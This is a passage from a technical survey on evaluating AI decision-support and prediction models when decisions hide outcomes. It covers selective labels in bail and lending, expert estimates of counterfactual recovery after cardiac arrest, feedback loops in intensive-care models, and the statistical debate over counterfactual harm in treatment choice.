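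The analyst should instead compare how patients fared when the doctors' decision matched the suggestion with how they fared when it did not. In the example, the results are 70% and 90%, which shows that the model is flawed. In real records, the analyst must also adjust for the reasons behind each decision.

### Coherent answers and plausible explanations

Nobody could check GPT-3.5's predictions about counterfactual loans directly, so Yang checked whether they made sense. Yang prompted the model to simulate four credit experts who discuss a loan until they agree. One borrower had repaid a loan at 14.99% interest in full after 36 months. Asked about a rate of 13.08%, the simulated experts discussed the borrower's debts and agreed that the borrower would have repaid after 22 months. A statistical survival model had predicted 8 months. The experts' reasoning seems sensible, but nobody can tell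 which prediction is closer because the borrower never had the loan at 13.08%.

Yang also tested whether the models' predictions followed two rules. A loan that defaulted should still default at a higher interest rate, and a loan that the borrower repaid should still be repaid at a lower one. GPT-3.5's predictions followed the first rule in 85.3% of cases and the second in 99.6%. Predictions from a later model, GPT-4o, followed both every time in a sample of 10,000 loans.

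A model that breaks such a rule gives good reason to distrust it, but obeying the rule is weak evidence that its predictions are accurate, because a program that predicts no change for any loan would obey both rules. The rules are also cross-world assumptions, like the assumption that a drug harms nobody.

The results also show that two coherent methods can give very different predictions. The actual default rate was 12.3%. Under the alternative interest rates, GPT-3.5 predicted 9.7% and the survival model 6.2%. Yang considers GPT-3.5's prediction more believable because it is closer to the actual default rate. But if the alternative interest rates would halve defaults, the survival model would be right.

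### Language-model guesses as extra data

A hospital may want to know how patients would fare on average under a new dosing rule, but its records help little if the rule calls for doses that doctors seldom gave. Earlier researchers asked clinicians to predict the missing outcomes. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead, with potassium and sodium infusions as examples.

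1. Take a patient who received, say, 20 units of potassium, and describe the patient's condition before the infusion.
2. Give the language model this description and a passage from a medical reference work, and ask what the patient's blood potassium would have been after 40 units.
3. Convert the guess into a score, which is 1 inside the normal range and falls as the level moves away from it.
4. Fit a regression to the real and guessed scores together, then use it to predict the average score under the new rule.

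The predictions were checked only for the dose each patient received. Five models from 2024 and 2025 predicted with useful accuracy whether the level would be below, within or above the normal range.

Mandyam and colleagues put the final estimates through a more demanding test. They divided the patients into two groups, for example those who received low doses and those who received high doses. They used the low-dose group's records and the guesses to estimate the average score under the high-dose group's treatment, then compared it with the high-dose patients' actual average. The guesses reduced the error substantially when the two groups' doses were very different. When they divided patients by sex, the doses were nearly the same and the error was close to zero without guesses. Adding more guesses stopped helping after a certain point.

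This tests predictions for doses that were rare in the data, but only on average. Errors about individual patients can cancel out, and the scoring formula gives some of them little weight. If the normal range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a dangerously low level of 2.5 still scores 0.92 under the published formula, so a prediction that is wrong by a full unit may hardly affect the estimate. Errors matter much more for sodium. If its normal range is 135 to 145, a level of 130 scores only 0.14.

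### Refuting a twin with ordinary records

Hospital records can show that a digital twin is wrong even when they omit the reasons for treatment. In the approach Cornish and colleagues proposed in 2023, the analyst looks for predictions that no amount of hidden confounding could reconcile with the records, rather than trying to confirm that the twin is right.

The useless drug from the discussion of hidden confounding shows how this works. Doctors treated half of the patients, and 16% of those treated died. Nobody knows how many of the untreated half would have died with the drug, but it could be anywhere from none to all of them. If everyone had taken the drug, the death rate would therefore have been between 8% (0.5 × 16%) and 58% (8% + 50%).

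| | Deaths in the records | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone took the drug | 16% of the treated | 8% | 58% | 25% |
| If nobody took it | 34% of the untreated | 17% | 67% | 25% |

A twin that predicts an average risk of death of 5% with the drug is wrong, regardless of what the records leave out. A twin that predicts 16% with the drug and 34% without it passes, even though its predictions imply that a useless drug prevents 18 deaths per 100 patients. The correct twin, which predicts 25% for both, also passes. The method can therefore show that some twins are wrong, but it cannot confirm that a twin is correct.

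The width of each range equals the share of patients who did not receive the action. If doctors gave the drug to 95% of patients, the range for the risk with the drug would be 5 percentage points wide, and the test would be strict. The range for the risk without it would be 95 points wide, and almost any prediction would pass. Treatment plans with many steps are hard to test for the same reason. If half of the patients follow the plan at each of three visits, one in eight follows it throughout, and the range is about 88 points wide.

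The analyst can make the test stricter by applying it separately to different kinds of patients, because a twin's errors may cancel out in the overall average. The analyst needs enough records in each group to compute a confidence interval around its range, and must correct for false alarms when testing many groups. Developers can then use a rejection to identify the patients and the treatment for which the twin's predictions are wrong.

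## How is AI decision support evaluated when the decision hides the outcome?

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether he would have come to court, or committed another crime, if released. Algorithms that advise judges predict these outcomes, so researchers can check the predictions only for defendants whom judges released. This is called the selective labels problem. It also affects lenders, who never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

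*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) gives bail figures for one jurisdiction. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear in court. Judges set bail for the other 31%. Of that group, 45% eventually got out, and 9% of the whole group failed to appear. The overall failure rate was 13%. But about 17% of all defendants stayed in jail, so if everyone had gone free, the rate could have been anywhere from 13% to 30%.

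Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test mostly for patients who already look ill, so a diagnostic tool's accuracy among tested patients may not hold for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies how to predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms, cites earlier work showing that scoring a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias its estimated performance.

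### Five guesses about detained defendants

Recorded outcomes can be misleading as well as incomplete. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. Among defendants denied bail, only 0.01% failed to appear, because the jail brought the rest to court. A model trained on these records would predict that the defendants judges trusted least are the most likely to appear.

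Steging and Zbiegień trained the same models in five ways, each with a different assumption about detained defendants. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows the scores of one model, XGBoost, for defendants whose outcomes are known.

| Treatment of detained defendants in training | What it assumes | Score |
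|---|---|---|
| Keep the record that they appeared | All would have appeared if released | 10.6 |
| Relabel them as failing to appear | None would have appeared if released | 10.6 |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of defendants | 11.4 |
| Leave them out and reweight the others | The records contain every reason for detention | 11.5 |
| Copy the outcomes of similar released defendants | Similar records mean similar behaviour | 11.0 |

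The first two rows are based on opposite assumptions but have the same score, so testing on released defendants cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. Yet the choice of assumption changed the predicted risks, sometimes by more than the choice of model did.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, so outcomes are observed under a lenient judge that would be unobserved under a strict one. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, their defendants are alike on average. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses random assignment and the differences in release rates to compare an algorithm with human judges through a method called contraction.

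1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until as many remain as a stricter judge would have released.
4. Compare the number who failed to appear with the stricter judge's number.

Suppose each judge has 1,000 defendants.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 150 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 90 |
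| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 200 the algorithm rates riskiest | 700 | 70 |

The last row has 20 fewer failures than the strict judge at the same release rate. But it describes the algorithm combined with the lenient judge, who had already detained 100 people, perhaps for reasons missing from the records. The algorithm alone might release 60 of those 100. If 60 of the other 640 people it would release failed to appear, its total would be between 60 and 120, depending on how many of the 60 detained people would also fail to appear. That could be better or worse than the strict judge's 90.

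Contraction also cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does. Beyond that point, researchers have to extrapolate. Between the two judges, 200 extra releases produced 60 extra failures, so linear extrapolation gives 180 failures if everyone were released. The true number could be anywhere from 150 to 250, and it would exceed 180 if the last 100 defendants are the riskiest.

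Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also relied on differences between judges. They studied New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and found similar results in national data. Their results suggested that an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions. The 2017 working-paper version suggests that one reason is that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

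### Reweighting and bounds

With only one decision-maker, or without random assignment, an analyst can apply inverse probability weighting to the released defendants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses a doubly robust version. Both methods assume no hidden confounding.

Judges often have information that is missing from the records. Suppose 200 defendants look identical on paper, and the judge releases the 100 who came to the hearing with their families. Ten of those fail to appear, while 40 of the other 100 would have failed to appear if released. Reweighting the released defendants gives an estimated risk of 10% for all 200, but the true figure is 25%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single answer if the records include all the relevant information the judge had and every kind of defendant has some chance of release.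 If the judge had more information, it gives a range of possible answers for certain measures of error.

Reweighting can fail even when the records contain everything the judge knew, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out. This can happen through a lack of overlap, where judges always detain a certain kind of defendant and so no outcomes are observed for that kind. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes, which helps only if the experts are right when they agree.

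Bounds require weaker assumptions. If all 200 defendants had been released, their failure rate would have been between 5% and 55%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) covers such ranges for many measures of an algorithm's performance, including calibration and squared error. An analyst can narrow a range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden and observed cases differ, much as a sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on hidden confounding.

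### Guarantees about the worst errors

A bank or hospital may worry more about a model's worst errors than its average error. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) derives bounds on a model's average loss among its worst predictions, such as the worst 5%. This measure is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

Selective labels can leave a model's error rate almost completely undetermined. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of 25% of applicants, and half of those applicants defaulted. One model predicts that nobody defaults and another that everybody does, so each is wrong for half of the known cases. If none of the hidden applicants would default, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants, and its error rate is 25% in the half of its predictions with the most errors. The second model's error rate in its worst half is 100%. If all of the hidden applicants would default, these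 two worst-half rates are reversed. More records of the same kind would not show which model is safer.

Mansouri therefore requires the analyst to choose a number Γ, the largest factor by which the odds of the outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded characteristics. In the example of the 200 defendants, the released had odds of 1 to 9 of failing to appear. With Γ = 3, the detained defendants' risk would be at most 25%, and the overall rate at most 17.5%. But the detained defendants' odds are actually six times those of the released, which makes the true overall rate 25%. A certificate based on Γ = 3 would be wrong, however much data was used.

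Once the analyst has chosen Γ, Mansouri's method gives the full range of tail risks that fit the data, then widens it to allow for sampling error. If the top of the range is below the lender's limit, the model passes. If one model's range lies entirely below another's, the first model has the lower tail risk.

Evaluating models on all applicants, rather than only those who received loans, can change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models on 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub, of which 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. A model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk among issued loans but the highest among all applicants, even with Γ = 1. This reversal is only suggestive, because 180,903 applicants had recorded credit scores below the lender's minimum and none of them got a loan, so their predicted outcomes are pure extrapolation.

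A cleaner test used only issued loans and deliberately hid about 55% of their outcomes, with a true Γ of 3. When Mansouri set Γ to 3, the ranges contained the true tail risk in 11 to 14 of 20 trials without an allowance for sampling error, and in 19 or 20 with a rough allowance. When Γ was set below 2, the ranges without the allowance never contained it. With Γ = 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models by their worst 5% of predictions, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. With Γ = 1, it ranked every pair but made 16 mistakes in 120 comparisons, which covered both the worst 5% and the worst 10%.

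Recovering some hidden outcomes narrows the range. Revealing about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the cases that contributed most to it were chosen, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random. This works when the outcome exists somewhere, as when a patient was treated at another hospital. If a lender rejected an applicant, there is no repayment outcome to recover, and the lender would have to make the loan to learn whether the applicant would repay.

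A low, certain tail risk does not make a model useful either. A model that predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone has a squared error of exactly 0.25 for every applicant, whether or not they default. Its worst 5% of predictions have a lower squared error than those of any model Mansouri fitted, but it can't help the lender distinguish between applicants.

### Showing the recommendation at random

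Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid most of these assumptions by randomising only whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. Courts can accept this design because the judge still decides every case.

The researchers judge each decision by Y(0), which here is what the defendant would do if released without bail. Releasing someone who then offends is a false negative. Imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended is a false positive, which cannot be observed. The table shows a trial with 1,000 defendants in each arm.

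| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 620 |
| Released, offended (false negatives) | 150 | 120 |
| Cash bail, outcome if released unknown | 250 | 260 |

Let N be the number in each arm who would not offend if released. Randomisation makes N the same in both arms, apart from chance. The judge alone has N − 600 false positives and the judge with AI has N − 620, so the AI prevents 20 false positives whatever N is. It also prevents 30 false negatives, making 50 fewer errors in total. The overall error rates remain unknown because N is unknown. The judge alone could have made from 170 to 400 errors, and the judge with AI 50 fewer, from 120 to 350.

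*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that this difference depends only on two numbers that many organisations already track, the share of people accepted (here, released) and the share who are accepted and then fail (the false negatives). If a false positive costs c times as much as a false negative, the change in total cost is (1 + c) times the change in false negatives minus c times the change in releases. With c = 1, 30 fewer false negatives and 10 fewer releases change the total cost by 2 × (−30) − (−10) = −50.

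An algorithm that decides alone is harder to evaluate because no arm of the trial uses it, but the analyst can compute its recommendation for every case. When the algorithm and the judge disagree, the outcome is on record if the judge released the defendant, but not if the judge set cash bail and the algorithm would have released them. Either the algorithm or the judge is wrong about each defendant whose outcome is missing, so each one shifts the difference between their error counts by one in either direction. The range of possible differences in error rates is therefore twice as wide as this group's share of all cases. Data from both arms can narrow the range.

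| Quantity | What the trial shows |
|---|---|
| False negatives, for the judge with or without AI | Identified |
| False positives, for the judge with or without AI | Not identified |
| Difference in either error between the judge with and without AI | Identified |
| Difference in total errors between AI alone and the judge | Bounds only |

The design requires that the recommendation affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant about his high risk score, since knowing the score might change the defendant's behaviour. The design also requires that seeing recommendations in some cases not influence the judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

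### The court experiment in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit. The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial's total.

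| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When judges saw the PSA, they agreed with it slightly more often but imposed cash bail about as often as without it. Their error rates did not change significantly for any of the three outcomes. The researchers describe these estimates as relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the number of cases gives a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points for total errors, before adjusting for defendants' characteristics. The study could therefore have missed a modest improvement.

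The PSA alone did worse than the judge. It produced substantially more false positives, even at the most favourable end of the bounds, and significantly more total errors for new violent crime. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

Which system is better depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar approach that weights missed court dates, new crimes and detention itself by how bad they are. In Dane County, the data favoured the judge over the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. The data did not favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

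Some of this result may reflect the formula's threshold for recommending cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, but only 5% of defendants were later recorded for a new violent crime. A rule that strict would produce many false positives even if its scores ranked defendants well. Contraction avoids this problem by comparing the algorithm and the judge at the same release rate. The bounds can also be computed for a more lenient version of the formula, but they would widen as it recommended release for more of the people whom judges did not release.

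The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, without running another trial. They described each defendant to the model and told it to act as a Dane County judge. The model was harsher than the real judge and made more errors overall, again mostly because of unnecessary cash bail.

They then looked for cases in which the PSA might help. Under the best rule they found, the judge sees the PSA only when its scores for missing court and new crime are fairly high and it flags a risk of violence. This rule lowered the error rate for new crime by only about one percentage point. Some defendants would offend whether or not the judge required cash bail, but all of these comparisons ignore what defendants would do under cash bail because taking both outcomes into account requires stronger assumptions.

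### When withdrawing life support hides recovery

Most patients who are still in a coma after their heart is restarted die after doctors withdraw or limit life support, or from multiple organ failure. Their deaths don't show whether they would have woken up with longer treatment. If researchers count them as patients who could not recover, a model mainly learns to predict whose life support doctors will withdraw or limit.

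Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to estimate the missing outcomes. Of 2,391 patients at one US centre, 1,431 had died while it was uncertain whether they could recover. Groups of three or four experts met by video to review each case, including the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven categories that ranged from no chance to more than 50%. The 38 experts spent 1,032 hours and gave 4,381 estimates.

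The typical estimate was below 1%, but the experts often disagreed about whether a patient had at least that much of a chance.

| Experts' view of the chance of recovery | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, others at least 1% | 686 | 47.9% |
| All at least 1% | 227 | 15.9% |

In 19% of cases, the highest and lowest estimates were at least three categories apart. Disagreement was less common at higher thresholds. For 86% of patients, all the experts put the chance below 10%.

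*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to test prediction models. It divided 2,497 patients from the same registry into 1,068 certain cases, whose outcome was known, and 1,429 uncertain ones. It measured the AUC and Brier score for the certain cases, and the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate for the uncertain ones.

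| Model | AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on certain cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| XGBoost trained on known outcomes and expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Neural network, moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

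The four models are equally good by AUC. But 68% of the certain cases recovered, so predicting a 68% chance of recovery for all of them would give a Brier score of 0.218. Both aligned neural networks scored worse than that on certain cases, the strongly aligned one because it predicted a low chance of recovery for nearly everybody.

The models faced this trade-off because they had less information than the doctors and experts. In Elmer and colleagues' data, 300 of the certain cases were in the deepest category of coma, and 63 of them (21%) recovered. Another 951 patients in that category were uncertain cases, and experts typically gave uncertain cases less than a 1% chance of recovery. The models had no brain scans or recordings of brain activity, so they gave the same prediction to certain and uncertain cases with the same recorded characteristics, and that prediction could not match both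 21% and less than 1%.

Neither number is the right prediction for a new patient in deep coma, because nobody yet knows which group the patient will join. If 1% of the 951 would have recovered, the recovery rate for the whole category is about 6%. Without the experts' estimates, the data show only that the rate is between 5% and 81%, though the upper end is implausible because some of these patients died of organ failure.

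Expert estimates may repeat the judgement that the model is supposed to improve on. Doctors learn which signs are hopeless from earlier patients, many of whom died after doctors saw those signs and withdrew treatment. Elmer and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The experts also knew that the patients they were assessing had died. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere, which suggests that local habits influence the estimates. A model that matches the experts closely may therefore have learned their pessimism. Shen and colleagues warn that agreement with the experts does not mean a model's probabilities are correct.

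To test the experts' calibration, Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcome concealed. This check can show whether experts would have given up on people who survived, but not whether one in a hundred patients with a 1% estimate would recover. Testing that would take hundreds of such patients kept on life support. Some countries prohibit withdrawal or rarely practise it, so their hospitals could serve as the lenient judge. But doctors there may still treat patients less intensively when they expect them to die.

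### When a model changes the data used to check it

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model influences the outcomes that researchers later use to validate it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail, only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives 9% to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, their predicted chance of survival drops to 0%.

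A useful model, by contrast, can look inaccurate. If a warning of dangerously low blood pressure leads doctors to treat the patient in time, the predicted event does not occur and the warning looks like a false alarm. The table gives invented numbers for 100 patients in each situation.

| | ECMO model | Blood-pressure warning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 9 survive | 60 have low blood pressure |
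| What doctors do | Withhold ECMO | Treat early |
| Recorded result | 8 survive | 20 have low blood pressure |
| Result under the other action | 40 survive with ECMO | 60 have low blood pressure without early treatment |
| Apparent accuracy | Almost perfect | Three times too high |
| Actual effect | 32 avoidable deaths | 40 cases prevented |

The harmful model would pass ordinary validation, and the helpful one would fail. Weighting could not fix the ECMO check if doctors always followed the model, because patients with the same recommendation would all receive the same treatment, leaving no overlap between treatment groups.

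Selective labels make the feedback worse when the model also decides whose outcomes are observed. If a lender accepts only applicants with a 2% risk of default, a model that estimates that risk correctly will have a Brier score of about 0.02, because nearly all of them repay. At a 20% risk, an equally correct model would score 0.16. Scoring models only on the loans they approve therefore favours those that approve only the safest applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the loss among accepted people keeps falling as the model's parameter rises, so a developer who looked only at that loss would raise the parameter to its limit.

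Balcarcel and colleagues recommend several remedies. Developers can use prediction under intervention, which does not become wrong merely because doctors start giving a treatment more or less often. They can also keep updating a model after release, but updating the ECMO model on its own results drove its prediction to 0%. Randomly withholding some recommendations, as in Dane County, would preserve cases that the model did not influence.

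The most direct test is a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole hospitals or wards to use the model or not and compares how all their patients fare. The ECMO model would fail such a trial if enough transplant patients in the hospitals not using it received ECMO and survived. These trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed.

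## Does a good decision need the individual counterfactual?

Even a cluster-randomised trial does not show what would have happened to any one patient under the other treatment. Statisticians disagree about whether someone choosing a treatment needs to know this. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl hold that a drug that cures some people and kills others differs from one that helps a few and kills none, even when both raise the survival rate by the same amount. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reply that this difference has no bearing on which treatment to choose.

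### One trial, two kinds of drug

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, work through Mueller and Pearl's example. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for women and men. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0 to 21% of either sex.

There are also records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. The table shows each result as a share of all women or all men.

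| | Took it, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Avoided it, recovered | Avoided it, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19% | 51% | 21% | 9% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |

The records are confounded, but combined with the trial they show exactly what the drug does to men.

1. If every man took the drug, 49% would recover. Men who chose it and recovered already make up 49% of all men, so none of the men who avoided it would have recovered with it.
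2. Men who avoided the drug and recovered make up 21% of all men. The drug would have harmed every one of them.
3. If no man took the drug, 21% would recover, and the men who avoided it already account for all of those recoveries. So every man who took the drug and recovered owes his recovery to it.

The drug therefore cures 49% of men and harms 21%. The same reasoning shows that it cures 28% of women and harms none.

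This is a strong case for looking beyond averages. The trial shows a gain of 28 percentage points for both sexes, but the drug is safe for women and would harm one man in five. That difference matters to anyone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. The share harmed also shows how far better information could improve recovery. A doctor who could tell which men the drug harms would raise the men's recovery rate from 49% to 70%, while no information could raise the women's rate above 49%.

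### Choosing by outcomes alone

Dawid and Senn would give the drug to every man about whom the doctor knows nothing else, because 49% of men recover with it and 21% without it. No other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries. They compare this with a rule that counts one harm as heavily as three cures. That rule withholds the drug from men, since 3 × 21 is more than 49, and 280 fewer of every 1,000 men recover. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how anyone could call that result ethical.

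They also argue that guessing a patient's pair of potential outcomes adds nothing. The doctor doesn't know the pair and so has to average over the possibilities, which gives just the two recovery rates. They also doubt that the pair exists, except in a fully deterministic world.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. A treatment causes counterfactual harm when a patient does worse than they would have done untreated. It causes interventionist harm when it gives worse results on average for people with the same known characteristics as the patient. Avoiding counterfactual harm amounts to maximising survival under extra limits on how many people the treatment may kill or fail to save. These limits can lower the maximum but never raise it, so under such a policy "in general, more people will die".

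Proponents can answer that some deaths are worse than others, and that a society may accept more deaths overall to avoid causing some. Sarvet and Stensrud acknowledge this answer and do not promote either approach. But they point out that, except in extreme cases, no patient will ever learn whether the treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody could check directly whether the policy had achieved its aim. They also doubt that medical ethics requires such a policy. A doctor who chooses either of two treatments with equal average results meets the usual standard of care, even if each treatment would kill some patients whom the other would save.

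### Asking the patient

In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue that Mueller and Pearl's comparison is uneven because only the counterfactual analysis used the records. The records show which treatment each person wanted, which is also useful to a doctor who cares only about outcomes. Combining the records with the trial gives separate recovery rates for people who want the drug and people who don't.

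| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who want it (70%) | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| Men who don't (30%) | 0% | 70% | −70 points |
| Women who want it (70%) | 27% | 0% | +27 points |
| Women who don't (30%) | 100% | 70% | +30 points |

If a doctor asks each man which treatment he would choose and gives him that one, 70% of men recover. This policy uses only average effects. Women do best if they all take the drug, including those who would rather not.

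Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this is no coincidence. When the trial and the records can properly be combined, the combined data prove that the drug harms somebody if and only if they also prove that its average effect is negative among the people who want it or among those who don't. The theorem doesn't address how much weight the harm deserves, so the two sides could still disagree about an unconscious man whose wishes nobody knows.

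The example is also unusual. Dawid and Senn prove that the data determine the exact share of people harmed only if, in both preference groups, at least one action has a guaranteed outcome. Sarvet and Stensrud remark that the men in this example were exceptionally good at avoiding any action that would certainly kill them. With the same trial results but less extreme records, Dawid and Senn find that the drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 12% of people.

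Combining the data also requires the people in the trial and in the records to be alike, including in what they want. Dawid and Senn think this is implausible even for two trials. They cite TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs that compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two parts had almost the same protocol, but their patients differed in important ways at the start, and the results for patients on lumiracoxib differed between the parts.

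### Choosing for group B

In the two-group trial, 90% of group B recover without the drug and 50% with it, so a doctor who values only recovery withholds it. The drug harms 40–50% of group B and cures at most 10%, so the doctor still withholds it if one harm weighs as much as two cures. A penalty for harm cannot change this choice, because it only lowers the value the doctor assigns to the drug.

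A penalty for harm can change the choice only where the drug helps on average. In group A, the drug has a large average benefit and harms at most 10% of patients, so the doctor would withhold it only if each harm counted as more than seven cures. The two approaches lead to different choices for a patient whose group the doctor cannot find out.

| | Drug cures | Drug harms | Recovery is the only value | Each harm counts as two cures |
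|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60–70% | 0–10% | Treat | Treat |
| Group B | 0–10% | 40–50% | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| Group unknown | 30–40% | 20–30% | Treat | Don't treat |

When patients' groups are unknown, withholding the drug spares 20 to 30 in every 100 from harm, but 10 fewer recover. Learning each patient's group would end the disagreement, because both doctors would then treat group A and not group B, and 80% of patients would recover.

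If the trial had not recorded the groups either, the doctor who penalises harm could not decide. The drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 40% of patients, and the net result per 100 patients could range from a gain of 10 cures to a loss of 30.

### Losses that add up

A loss function scores how bad each result is, and a good policy keeps the average loss low. An ordinary loss depends only on the action and its outcome. A counterfactual loss also depends on what would have happened under the other actions. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) work out for which counterfactual losses data can be used to compare policies.

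Consider two losses for the drug. Both count 1 point for each patient who does not recover.

- The needless-treatment loss adds 0.1 when a doctor treats someone who would have recovered anyway.
- The harm loss adds 1 when a doctor treats someone whom the drug harms, which is the same as counting each harm as two cures.

Needless treatment here includes treating a patient whom the drug harms, since that patient would have recovered without it. The table shows how much treating each kind of patient adds to the loss, compared with not treating them.

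| Kind of patient | Needless-treatment loss | Harm loss |
|---|---|---|
| The drug cures them | −1 | −1 |
| The drug harms them | +1.1 | +2 |
| They recover either way | +0.1 | 0 |
| They recover neither way | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we replace two people, one who recovers with or without the drug and one who recovers in neither case, with one whom the drug cures and one whom it harms. In both pairs, one person would recover if both took the drug, and one would recover if neither did, so no trial could detect the change. The pair's total needless-treatment loss is +0.1 before and after the swap, but its total harm loss rises from 0 to +1, so the harm loss depends on something the data do not show.

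The needless-treatment loss is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on the action and only one potential outcome, so an analyst can estimate each term from one arm of the trial. In the two-group trial without recorded groups, the average loss is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.45 for treating everyone and 0.50 for treating nobody. The harm loss is not additive because its extra point depends on both potential outcomes. Under that loss, the average for treating everyone could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80.

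Koch and Imai prove the general result for any number of actions and any outcome with a limited number of values. If consistency, exchangeability and overlap hold, the difference in average loss between any two policies is identified in every possible population if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss may also include a term that depends on all of a person's outcomes together, as long as that term doesn't depend on the doctor's action. The term cancels out when an analyst compares policies, as the unknown number of harmless defendants does in the court trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Koch and Imai also give a procedure that determines, without any data, whether a loss is additive.

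One way around the restriction is to assume that the drug never harms anyone. With yes-or-no outcomes, this assumption makes every counterfactual loss additive, but no trial can confirm that it holds.

### Does an additive loss say anything new?

When there are only two actions, a good decision does not need the individual counterfactual if the loss is additive. Koch and Imai show that every such loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the action taken and its outcome. For example, the needless-treatment loss is equivalent to valuing a recovery without the drug at 1.1 and a recovery with it at 1. Dawid and Senn could use that rule without mentioning counterfactuals.

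With three or more actions, an additive loss can lead to choices that no ordinary loss can reproduce. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain each of two defendants. A new crime adds 100 points to the loss, supervision adds 30 and detention adds 40. Detention adds another 16 if the defendant would have committed no crime under supervision.

| | Risk if released | Risk if supervised | Risk if detained | Loss if released | Loss if supervised | Loss if detained |
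|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision has no effect | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 | 80 | 48 |
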